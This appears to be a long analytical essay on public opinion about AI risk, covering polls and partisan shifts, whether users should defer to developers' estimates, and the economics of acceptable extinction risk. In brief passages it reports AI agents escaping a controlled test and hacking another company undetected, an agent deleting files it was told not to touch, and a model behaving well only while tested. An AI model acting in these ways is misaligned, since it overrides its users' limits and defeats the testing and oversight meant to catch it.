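The method measures how appealing a message is compared with the others, not how many people it would move to act. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would lead 11. If people consistently preferred the jobs message, the extinction message would score far lower in the test, although it would bring in almost as many signatures. It is also possible that none of the messages would lead anyone to sign. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can also greatly affect the theme's score. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme.

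Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The message test didn't measure any of these. The history of nuclear weapons also casts doubt on the first. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected both public opinion and policy, but they argue that millions of people then remembered the Second World War and knew what had happened to Hiroshima. That may be right, but it would mean that a reluctance to think about death is not enough to stop people from acting.

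A simpler explanation is that people act when they think it will make a difference. A woman who leaves the Harvard event with an estimate of 57% instead of 50% is more worried, but if she believes her signature won't change what OpenAI does, she has no more reason to sign a petition than before. The truck driver Ron Theusch felt he could do nothing to control AI, and raising his estimate of the danger wouldn't change that. Parents who worry about chatbots, by contrast, can remove one from their child's phone right away.

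Even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job worries with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Internet searches are a little closer to behaviour than survey answers. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the CAIS statement and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This fits their view that people respond more to concrete harm than to warnings about the future. But some of those searches may have come from curiosity, and we can't tell from a single rise what caused it.

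### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the public heard about actual misbehaviour by AI as well as predictions. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and at first neither company knew about it. In September researchers at the leading developers warned publicly about extinction, and several company heads called for a slower pace.

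In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March.

A rise of three points may be nothing more than chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was the same size, the margin of error for the difference between them is:

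1.96 × √( 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 ) = 0.038, or about 4 points

The true change could therefore plausibly be anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 respondents for a three-point rise to reach the edge of the margin of error. Calling the September figure "the highest since March" adds little, because if the pollsters asked the question once a month and opinion never changed, September would still have had a one-in-seven chance of being the highest of the seven months.

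A larger Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October also shows little sign of a dramatic change. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same as in August 2025. The October poll included 3,526 registered voters, so a large shift should have been visible. But between the same two polls, opposition to the government using AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57%.

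The incidents may still have had an effect that this question didn't measure. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI *could* get out of control, and now thinks it probably will, would give the same answer both times. In September YouGov reported that Americans' concerns about AI were rising quickly, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings. Even if the rise is real, polls like these can't separate the effects of the hacking and the warnings, because the two came so close together.

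Interviewing the same people before and after such events, as Dubèl and colleagues did in the Netherlands, would give a clearer answer because chance differences between samples would matter much less.

### Trust in companies and government

How people take a warning depends partly on what they think of whoever gives it. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from the heads of AI companies, and Americans don't think highly of those companies' motives. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a poll from May, large majorities thought AI companies encouraged AI use to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and medicine or to make everyday tasks easier, so many people must see both selfish and generous motives in the same companies.

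Distrust of these companies can make their warnings either more or less convincing. One listener may become more worried about AI, reasoning that a company wouldn't admit its product was dangerous unless it had to. Another may be no more worried, suspecting that a firm calling for a slowdown wants to hold back its rivals. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, so the calls for a slowdown had evidently not convinced most people that the companies had the problem under control.

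In the May CBS poll, two-thirds of Americans thought that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI was used appropriately. Those people were especially likely to expect AI to cost jobs. But a generally pessimistic person would give both answers, so the link doesn't show that distrust of government causes worry about jobs.

Pew Research Center asked about confidence in the government and the companies in 2024 and again in February 2026. The table shows the share with little or no confidence. It counts independents who lean towards a party as part of that party.

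| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

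Confidence in the government changed because people tend to trust it more when their own party runs it. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in 2024, and Donald Trump, a Republican, was president in 2026.

The companies had no such change in leadership, but opinion about them also split by party. Distrust fell by 7 points among Republicans and rose by 6 among Democrats, so the national figure stayed at 59%.

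### How Democrats and Republicans changed places

The parties also switched places in their opinion of AI itself. In late 2024 the Rutgers team found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026 the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. The team used opt-in samples, but an error in sampling would have to affect the two parties in opposite directions to produce this result.

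Worry about extinction has also split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Conservatives' concern hardly changed during those three years of warnings, going from 45% to 44%.

Party cues are a likely cause. A party cue is a politician's public position that voters use as a shortcut when forming their own opinion. Few people have time to study AI, but most know which politicians they trust. When a leader takes a clear position, supporters who had no firm view tend to adopt it, and some opponents move the other way because they distrust the leader. Cues work best on new and complicated subjects, and less well when people have their own experience of the subject or when leaders of the same party disagree.

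Trump has given clear cues. He supports fast AI development and has called warnings about it a "hoax", according to ABC News. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. But the cues on the right are mixed, because Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, has also called for federal action on AI.

A Democrat could also have become more worried without following anyone's lead. The danger from AI depends partly on who oversees it, so if she thinks the Trump administration won't restrain the companies, she has a reason to see more risk in 2026 than she did in 2024. Repeated polls alone can't separate this explanation from party cues, but researchers could do so with an experiment that shows people the same proposal with or without the name of a politician who supports it.

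Comparisons between countries offer some evidence that cues shape opinion. A Politico poll in September asked people in the United States, Canada and four European countries about AI. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, says that political differences were more noticeable in the United States than in Europe and Canada. The technology is much the same everywhere, so the wider party gap in the United States probably has something to do with American politics.

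American voters are still far from dividing neatly by party. The Blaze reported the Politico results by how people had voted in 2024, so its figures appear here under the party of the candidate they supported:

| Source and date of poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
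| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |
| The Blaze, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 72% | 61% |
| The Blaze, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |

CBS News concluded from its own September poll that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". This is consistent with the 16-point gap between parties in the table, because people within each party also disagree a lot. Suppose we try to guess whether each person in the ABC poll called AI good or bad for society. If we guess "bad" for everyone, we are right about 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans, or 55% on average if the parties are the same size. If we guess "bad" for Democrats and "good" for Republicans, we are right 57% of the time, because 51% of Republicans said "good", so knowing a person's party improves our guesses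 by only two points.

The 16-point gap between the parties on extinction, like the differences between countries, can't come from a difference in the danger itself. Unless the parties' voters know different facts, at least one party's voters are responding to something besides the evidence about AI, and the table doesn't show which party's.

### Why voters in both parties still want strict rules

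Republicans have replaced Democrats as the party more confident in AI, but most people in both parties still want it regulated. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said AI should be strictly regulated.

These positions are compatible. A person can trust airlines and still want the government to inspect aircraft, and may trust them because of those inspections. Republicans' confidence in AI also did not extend very far to the companies that build it, since 53% of Republicans told Pew they had little or no confidence in them. Democrats can want rules while doubting that the present government will write good ones, because the rules would outlast it.

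Concern about jobs also crosses party lines. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll that CNA reported, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Fewer saw competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%) as a threat. People who fear for their jobs have a reason to want rules on AI, whatever their party's leaders say about extinction.

The wording of the questions probably makes the parties look more united than they are. The phrase "strict regulation" leaves open what companies would have to stop doing and who would pay for it, so people can support it while imagining different rules. The parties differ more on some specific measures. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centres. In the Politico poll reported by The Blaze, 58% of voters on the left wanted to pause AI development,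 while 44% of voters on the right wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue.

Party cues may also be starting to affect support for regulation. In the Rutgers survey in July, the gap between the parties was five points. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of early October, after Trump had spent September rejecting calls for restrictions, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, a gap of 19 points. The question wording and samples differed between the two surveys, so the gap may not have grown. If it did, it grew because more Democrats supported regulation, since Republican support was no lower in October than in July.

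## Whether users should accept developers' estimate of the risk

Voters who take their opinion of AI from a party leader rely on someone who may know little more about it than they do. Developers know far more, so it might seem sensible for users to adopt developers' estimates of how likely AI is to cause serious harm. Philosophers use the term "deference" for adopting another person's judgement because that person is better placed to know. Most of us defer to a doctor about a lump or to a pilot about the weather.

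### What developers can see

Developers have used models that the public has never seen and know how those models behaved in safety tests. They also hear about incidents that their company may announce weeks later or not at all. When OpenAI's agents hacked another company, some people at the companies knew before chatbot users did, so anyone outside who estimated the risk in the meantime was missing an important fact.

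In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman compares a person choosing between experts to a juror choosing between eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. By that standard, developers are good witnesses to what their own models do, though OpenAI didn't notice the hacking at first. The comparison works less well for long-run risk, because nobody has yet seen the systems people fear.

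An estimate of long-run risk also depends on many things besides AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires that companies build a system capable of causing one (a 60% chance), that they then lose control of it (20%), and that governments and other companies fail to contain the damage (30%). Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3.6%. A developer's knowledge is most useful for estimating the first figure and fairly useful for the second. It helps little with the third, which depends on how institutions behave in an emergency. If a specialist in disaster response persuades a user that the third figure should be 60%, her total becomes 7.2%, twice the developer's estimate, even though she doesn't dispute anything he knows about AI.

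Developers have even less of an advantage in predicting job losses. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, written in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini (2025) predicts that companies will replace people with AI even where people would do the work better, because AI never asks for a raise. He may be right, but this is a prediction about managers, which an economist or a personnel director could make with at least as much authority. Carlini himself separates AI's capabilities from its effects on society. He is excited about the capabilities and, because of them, worried about the effects.

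A confident tone is also a poor sign of inside knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology that predicts the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. A chief executive or an investor may therefore sound surer than the engineers who ran the tests.

### Why developers might underestimate the risk

An engineer at an AI company has reasons to hope that the risk is small. Her salary depends on the work continuing, and strict new rules could lower the value of any shares she owns. She also probably doesn't want to believe that she has spent her career on something that could kill people. Goldman points out that such interests can distort an expert's opinion even when the expert is sincere.

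Such effects can be large in other industries. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to fund analyses of drugs that already looked promising, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

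In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a similar pattern among toxicologists in Paul Slovic's research. Those in industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in universities or government. But the toxicologists disagreed with one another much less than they disagreed with the public, so a biased expert may still be closer to the truth than an unbiased novice.

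Career choice could lower developers' average estimate of the risk even if pay affected nobody's judgement, because more worried engineers may avoid AI companies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 engineers qualified to work for these companies, half put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and half at 20%, for an average of 11%. If 40% of the less worried half take jobs there but only 10% of the more worried half do, the companies employ 200 people who say 2% and 50 who say 20%. The average among staff is then (200 × 2 + 50 × 20) ÷ 250, or 5.6%, about half the average for all 1,000 engineers.

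This selection can work in the other direction too, as it does among safety staff, whose budgets also depend on other people thinking the danger is great. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract money, and this could happen in AI safety as easily as in any other field. Nobody has measured either bias among the leading developers' staff, so users can't correct precisely for either one.

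### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman rejects some philosophers' view that a novice can only trust an expert blindly, since the novice can't check the expert's reasons. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' interests, the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, what other experts think of their competence (including their qualifications), and how often they have been right before.

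Most chatbot users can't tell whether a technical argument about AI is sound, but they can sometimes tell whether the person making it has answered the other side. A developer might say that testing would expose a dangerous model before its release, and a critic might reply that a model could behave well only while people are testing it. If the developer then just repeats that the tests are thorough, a listener has some reason to favour the critic, even if she understands nothing about the tests. Goldman thinks this evidence is useful but delicate, because a practised speaker can seem to have answered an objection when he hasn't. Noticing that a reply has missed the point can also take expertise that the listener lacks.

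Qualifications are easier to check. But Geoffrey Hinton's qualifications show that he understands neural networks, not that he can forecast what governments will do about them.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Users can check developers' forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year in the same way, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction, because it has never happened.

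Even a modest warning can be hard to judge afterwards. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. Carlini attended on behalf of Google and argued that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now says he was "right for the wrong reasons", because GPT-2 did no damage only because it was too incompetent to hurt anyone, and the guests who worried about later models had a better argument than he did. OpenAI's warning would count as a false alarm if judged on GPT-2 alone, but the company might deserve credit for the broader warning.

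Superforecasters come closest to passing Goldman's test because they have good records on other questions, and they think a major AI accident or attack by 2050 is much more likely than the public does. Their success at forecasting events a year or two ahead is only weak evidence that they can forecast events as far off as 2050. Still, a user who followed the people with the best records would raise her estimate of the chance of such an accident or attack.

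### What a developer's statement is worth

A user can learn from developers without copying them by using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In a hypothetical case, a user thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high and an 80% chance that it is low. The developers know more than she does, but they lean towards reassurance. When the risk is low, they say "low" 90% of the time and "high" 10% of the time. When the risk is high, they still say "low" 60% of the time and "high" only 40% of the time.

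Now picture 100 situations like hers. The risk is high in 20 of them, and developers say "low" in 12 of those. It is low in the other 80, and developers say "low" in 72 of those. She therefore hears "low" 84 times, and the risk is really high in 12 of the 84, or about 14%. Developers say "high" in the remaining 16 cases, and the risk really is high in 8 of them. In symbols:

P(risk is high, given that developers say "high") = (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 50%

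Reassurance moves her only from 20% to 14%, because she would probably hear it whatever the truth was. A warning moves her from 20% to 50%, because developers who lean towards reassurance seldom give one without cause. Their bias makes their calm less informative and their alarm more so. (The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

How much three warnings should raise a user's estimate depends on whether the developers reached their conclusions independently. Her odds of high risk start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each independent warning multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4. If three developers independently say "high", her odds become 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 16, which is a probability of 94%. If two of them are only repeating the first, she should count one warning, which gives a probability of 50%.

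According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's thousand obedient followers fail this condition because they agree with him whether he is right or wrong. A colleague who agrees with the first expert 80% of the time regardless of the facts would also fail it.

Developers form their opinions more independently than a guru's followers do, but not fully independently. They read the same papers and move between the same few companies, as Jacob Coxon did. Sunstein describes how people with little information of their own adopt the opinion of whoever spoke before them, until a whole community appears to agree, and he thinks experts are vulnerable to this too. In the example, three real warnings would therefore support a probability somewhere between 50% and 94%.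 Three reassurances from people who share an employer should likewise count for less than three independent ones.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger on purpose. A warning that a product could end civilisation also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors and customers. It may also lead governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

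An AI researcher made the second argument in a 2023 article in The Conversation, published just after the CAIS statement. Sam Altman had suggested that the US government license companies to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, a smaller rival of OpenAI, described licences as "a kinda moat", meaning protection against competitors. The article also cites a memo, apparently leaked from Google, which said neither Google nor OpenAI had such protection. If that was true, both companies had a motive to ask for regulation.

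To include this suspicion in the example, suppose developers say "high" in 30% of cases when the risk is low, instead of 10%. Out of 100 situations, she now hears 8 justified warnings and 24 unjustified ones, so a warning raises her estimate of the chance that the risk is high only to 8 ÷ 32, or 25%.

| The user starts at 20% and hears | If developers warn in 10% of low-risk cases | If developers warn in 30% of low-risk cases |
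|---|---|---|
| "The risk is low" | 14% | 18% |
| "The risk is high" | 50% | 25% |

A self-serving warning is still a reason for a user to worry slightly more. It would be useless as evidence only if developers warned in 40% of low-risk cases, as often as they do when the risk is high. It would be a reason to worry less only if they warned more often when the risk was low than when it was high.

The advertising theory also can't easily explain warnings from people who have left the developers, such as Hinton and Coxon. Some people who dismissed the danger had interests too. The article mentions that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was unconvinced by predictions of doom and wanted AI models to be open to everyone. Meta had money at stake in whether governments would restrict such models, but the article questions only the motives of the companies asking for rules. It also gives another reason for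 calm, that ChatGPT wasn't close to the kind of superintelligence that might threaten humanity. That judgement was about the systems of 2023 and can't settle what later ones will do.

A user can give more weight to a warning when the person giving it gives up more to do so. Asking for licences that your company will easily obtain takes little sacrifice, so the 30% rate might be about right for that kind of warning. Resigning from a well-paid job is a large sacrifice, as is holding back a finished product, which Mark Zuckerberg says Meta did with Muse for safety reasons. Few people would do either if they thought the risk was low, so a rate of 10% or less seems more plausible for these warnings. Being told that the risk is "high" would then move the user's estimate to 25% in the first case and to 50% or more in the second.

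### What a thousand conversations show

Users have some evidence of their own. Take someone who has had 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, and suppose that it has never once urged her to break the law. If the chance of this failure in each conversation is p, the chance of 1,000 conversations without it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with her experience, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

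(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.003, or 0.3%

If the true rate were above 0.3%, she would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives this upper limit approximately.

The calculation assumes that every conversation carries the same chance of failure, that one conversation doesn't affect the next, that the company hasn't changed the model, and that she would notice a failure. Companies update their models often, so some of her thousand conversations were probably with an older version. If most of them were about recipes, she has mainly tested how the chatbot answers questions about recipes. The result also covers only one kind of failure, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbot invents a medical fact.

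Even a 0.3% failure rate would be alarming across a whole population. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had just one conversation a week, that rate would mean 3.6 million failures every week, although most people could have hundreds of conversations without seeing one. A developer that checked a billion conversations and found no failures could put the rate below 3 in a billion. Users therefore have good reason to defer to developers on how often known failures occur in existing chatbots, provided that developers look for the failures and publish what they find.

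Her thousand pleasant conversations are almost no evidence about long-run risk. Even if a company is going to lose control of a far more powerful system in 2035, the chatbot of 2026 would most likely still give good advice about soup. She would have had the same conversations whether the risk was high or low, so by Bayes' theorem her 20% estimate should stay at 20%. GPT-2, Carlini's example, is a real case in which a model's harmlessness was no guide to what more capable models would do.

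Some experiences are a little more informative. If a user tells an AI agent not to touch her files and then finds that it has deleted some, she has seen a small version of the problem safety researchers worry about. Developers have probably seen it too, and in more capable models.

### What users know better

Users can judge some present harms better than developers can. OpenAI can count how often a student opens ChatGPT, but it can't see whether she can still plan an essay without it. An illustrator knows which clients have stopped calling. A man may notice that his wife now takes her worries to a chatbot instead of to him, and no safety test at an AI company would detect that. Goldman distinguishes statements that only experts can check from those that ordinary people can check, and statements about these harms are of the second type. When young users say that chatbots hurt their creativity,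 a developer who has never met them has little basis for telling them they are wrong.

But people often know what has changed in their lives without knowing why. The illustrator may have lost her clients to a recession or a cheaper illustrator. The man's wife may have stopped confiding in him before she tried a chatbot. To establish the cause, researchers would need experiments like those on how ChatGPT affects opinion.

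AI can also harm people who never find out. Carlini notes that companies use AI to screen tenants and job applicants, and that people it wrongly rejects have no way of learning why. A man who can't find a flat may blame bad luck when a faulty program rejected him. He and the developer may both know too little to estimate how common such mistakes are, but the landlord's records might show how often they happen.

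### Values or mistakes?

Slovic thinks that treating a user's opinion only as a guess at a probability, as this section has so far, leaves out much of its value. People dread a hazard more when it is involuntary or unfairly distributed, for example, and he regards such features as legitimate concerns that experts usually omit. He calls lay thinking a "rival rationality" and wants experts to respect it.

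Sunstein, reviewing Slovic's work, argues that much of this supposed rationality is factual error. He cites Slovic's own data, in which people ranked smoking 9th among ninety hazards and marijuana 85th, although both are voluntary. They ranked pesticides near the top and X-rays only 30th. Sunstein doubts that fairness or free choice could explain this order. People also overestimated deaths from tornadoes and murder and underestimated deaths from asthma and diabetes. Sunstein attributes this partly to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

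He also objects to Slovic's method. The people in Slovic's studies rated hazards on qualities that his team had chosen, including dread and lack of control, rather than bringing up those qualities themselves. Someone who wrongly believed that pesticides kill huge numbers of people might well rate them as dreadful and uncontrollable for that reason. Her mistake about the deaths would then have produced the ratings that Slovic uses to explain her fear.

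Sunstein also borrows an explanation from Howard Margolis, who thought people often notice either the risks of something or its benefits, but not both. Parents in New York demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools, even though experts thought the danger was small. When the work closed schools for weeks, many of the same parents turned against it. The asbestos was no safer than before, but they had now noticed the drawbacks of removing it. If Margolis is right, chatbot users could easily make the opposite mistake and overlook the risks of AI, because they see its benefits every day and seldom see a serious harm.

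Sunstein doesn't always side with experts. He calls them "genuinely obtuse" if they consider only the number of lives at stake, and he thinks it reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause great suffering or mainly threaten children.

The dispute continued after Sunstein published a book on the subject. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, argued that people's fears reflect their cultural values, and that experts' cost-benefit analysis hides conflicts between those values instead of resolving them. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that culture's influence on what people fear results from the ordinary limits of human thinking. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that values shape experts' assessments too, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing the public's fears as failures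 of reasoning.

This disagreement matters more for who should make the rules than for how likely users should think a catastrophe is. Suppose Slovic is right, and a woman who tells a pollster that AI is "high risk" means that companies are imposing a danger on her without asking. She could still agree with a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Her objection may justify stricter rules, but it gives her no reason to think the chance is higher. If Sunstein is right and she has misjudged the facts, she should move towards the experts' estimate.

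Sunstein's case for trusting experts is strongest where they have counted deaths, and AI experts can't do that for a loss of control over AI. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, AI experts may have little advantage over novices when they guess at events that have never happened, though we should still believe them about what their tests found.

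Following the experts wouldn't always make the public calmer. In most of Sunstein's examples, the public is more frightened than the experts. But AI experts think a major accident or attack is more likely than the public does, so a user who took Sunstein's advice would worry more about one.

### When a user's estimate should be higher

To compare the user in the example with a developer, we can express her view as a single probability of catastrophe. If "high" risk means a 20% chance of catastrophe this century and "low" risk means a 1% chance, her initial estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8%. When a developer assures her that the risk is low, her probability that it is high falls to 14%, and her estimate becomes 0.14 × 20% + 0.86 × 1%, or about 3.7%. Even after taking his assurance into account, she is right to give a figure almost four times his 1%.

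The user's estimate should stay above the developer's by an amount that depends on how often developers would reassure her if the risk were high. If developers answered correctly 90% of the time, whether the risk was high or low, hearing "low" would bring her estimate down to about 1.5%, and it would be stubborn of her to insist on 4%.

Distrust alone can't justify raising her estimate. If she decides that a company's reassurances are worthless, she should ignore them, which leaves her at her original 4.8%. To go higher, she needs other evidence. That might be a higher estimate from forecasters with good records and no shares in AI, or research on a part of the problem that developers don't study, such as how banks respond to fraud. For harms to her own work or relationships, it might be what she has seen herself.

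When a developer raises the alarm, a user's estimate of the risk should usually be lower than his. If he says the risk is high, her estimate rises from 4.8% to 10.5%, or to about 5.8% if she suspects him of advertising, while his is 20%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is a good reason for a user who had never considered extinction to take it seriously. She needn't adopt his number, because people who speak out tend to be more worried than their colleagues. A well-informed user will often think extinction more likely than a calm developer does and less likely than a frightened one does.

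## Whether the same risk should trouble users more than developers

Suppose a user and a developer have compared their evidence and agree there is a 5% chance that AI will kill them both. They can still disagree about whether companies should keep building it. They may have different amounts to gain if all goes well, and only the developer helped create the danger.

### How much risk a gain is worth

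Call a person's gain if all goes well G, her loss in a catastrophe L, and the probability of the catastrophe p. On average, the gamble pays if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + L)

Let L, the loss from dying, be 100 for everyone, since each person has one life to lose. The developer gets a high salary, shares and interesting work from AI, so let her gain be 10. She should accept a risk of up to 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. The user gets quicker emails and some help with cooking. If that is worth 1 to him, his limit is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. At a risk of 5%, the developer's expected result is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or +4.5, and the user's is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or −4.05. So although they agree on all the facts, she has good reason to want AI development to continue and he has good reason to want it to stop.

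The numbers are invented, and the disagreement depends on the developer caring only about herself. If she counted 99 users' gains and losses equally with her own, the total gain would be 10 + 99, or 109, and the total loss would be 10,000. Her limit would then be 109 ÷ 10,109, or about 1.1%, almost the same as the user's.

The rule also judges a gamble by its average result. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that this makes sense when similar risks come up many times. If a seat-belt law lowers expected deaths from 400 a year to 300, it will save about 100 people in most years. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the results can't average out over repeated cases. Someone can therefore refuse a 0.5% risk of extinction without being irrational, even if that risk is below their limit.

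The most doubtful number in the example is the user's gain of 1. Suppose AI also leads to cures for common diseases, worth 10 to everyone. The user's gain rises to 11 and his limit becomes 11 ÷ 111, or 10%, while the developer's limit rises to 20 ÷ 120, or 17%. Both would now accept the 5% risk. A user with a cancer that AI might cure could have a gain of 40 and a limit of 29%, so she would have less reason than a healthy developer to want AI companies to stop.

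But medicine may be a reason to build AI eventually without being a reason to build it quickly. Suppose a delay would cut the risk from 5% to 1%, but some people would die waiting, which would reduce the value of the cures from 10 to 8. The healthy user expects about 5.5 without the delay (0.95 × 11 − 5) and 7.9 with it (0.99 × 9 − 1), so he should want to wait. If a rival would overtake the developer's company during the delay and reduce her private gain from 10 to 2, she expects 14 without the delay and 8.9 with it, so she should want to hurry. But if every company waited and she kept 8 of her 10, she would expect 14.8 with the delay and would agree with the user. This is one reason a developer might sincerely want an industry-wide slowdown but refuse to slow down alone.

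### What growth and longer lives are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used economic estimates instead of invented gains and losses to ask how great a risk of extinction society should accept in return for much faster growth. The figures here come from the 2023 working paper, which was later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024).

He starts with the value economists place on an American life, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 an average American consumes in a year.

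The acceptable risk then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 2, Jones's equation for a person's wellbeing becomes:

wellbeing = 7 − 1 ÷ consumption

Here average American consumption today is 1 and being dead counts as 0, so an average person's wellbeing is 6. Doubling her consumption raises it to 6.5, and even infinite wealth can't raise it above 7. If she could become infinitely rich at once, she would gain 1 and risk losing 6, so the rule above limits the acceptable risk to 1 ÷ 7, or 14%. Jones's own limit is half that, 7.1%, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring her about half the gain without AI.

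The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that is acceptable under each version of the model. In the columns with a halved death rate, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200.

| Value of γ | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (extra consumption loses value slowly) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
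| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 (extra consumption loses value quickly) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, money alone justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one, because a second car adds less to a person's life than the first, while a second century of life could be about as good as the first. Jones's model therefore supports the medical objection to the simple example if AI would halve the death rate, which he assumes for illustration and doesn't predict.

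Small disagreements about the danger can also lead to opposite conclusions. In a simpler version of the model, with γ at 1, if each year of AI-driven growth carries a 1% risk of extinction, the best choice is to continue for 40 years and accept a total risk of one in three. If the annual risk is 2%, the best choice is to stop immediately.

Jones's model also reverses the first example. He points out that people with little money should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the average has a wellbeing of 5 and could gain up to 2, so her limit for infinite wealth is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. An engineer who consumes five times the average has a wellbeing of 6.8 and could gain up to 0.2, so her limit is 0.2 ÷ 7, or 3%. Both limits leave out ordinary growth. A poor user should therefore be much less troubled by the risk than a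 rich developer.

That conclusion depends on the poor user getting her share of the gains. Jones's model gives everyone the same rate of growth, so nobody in it loses a job to AI. Whether users or developers have more reason to worry therefore depends heavily on how societies would divide the gains, which his model doesn't predict. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, poorer Americans were much less hopeful than rich ones about AI's effect on their daily lives, which suggests they don't expect an equal share.

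The model may also set the acceptable risk of extinction too high. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also counts a larger population as a benefit. In one example, doubling life expectancy doubles the number of people alive, so a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it. A user gains nothing from sharing the planet with twice as many people, so she could reasonably set a lower limit than the planner.

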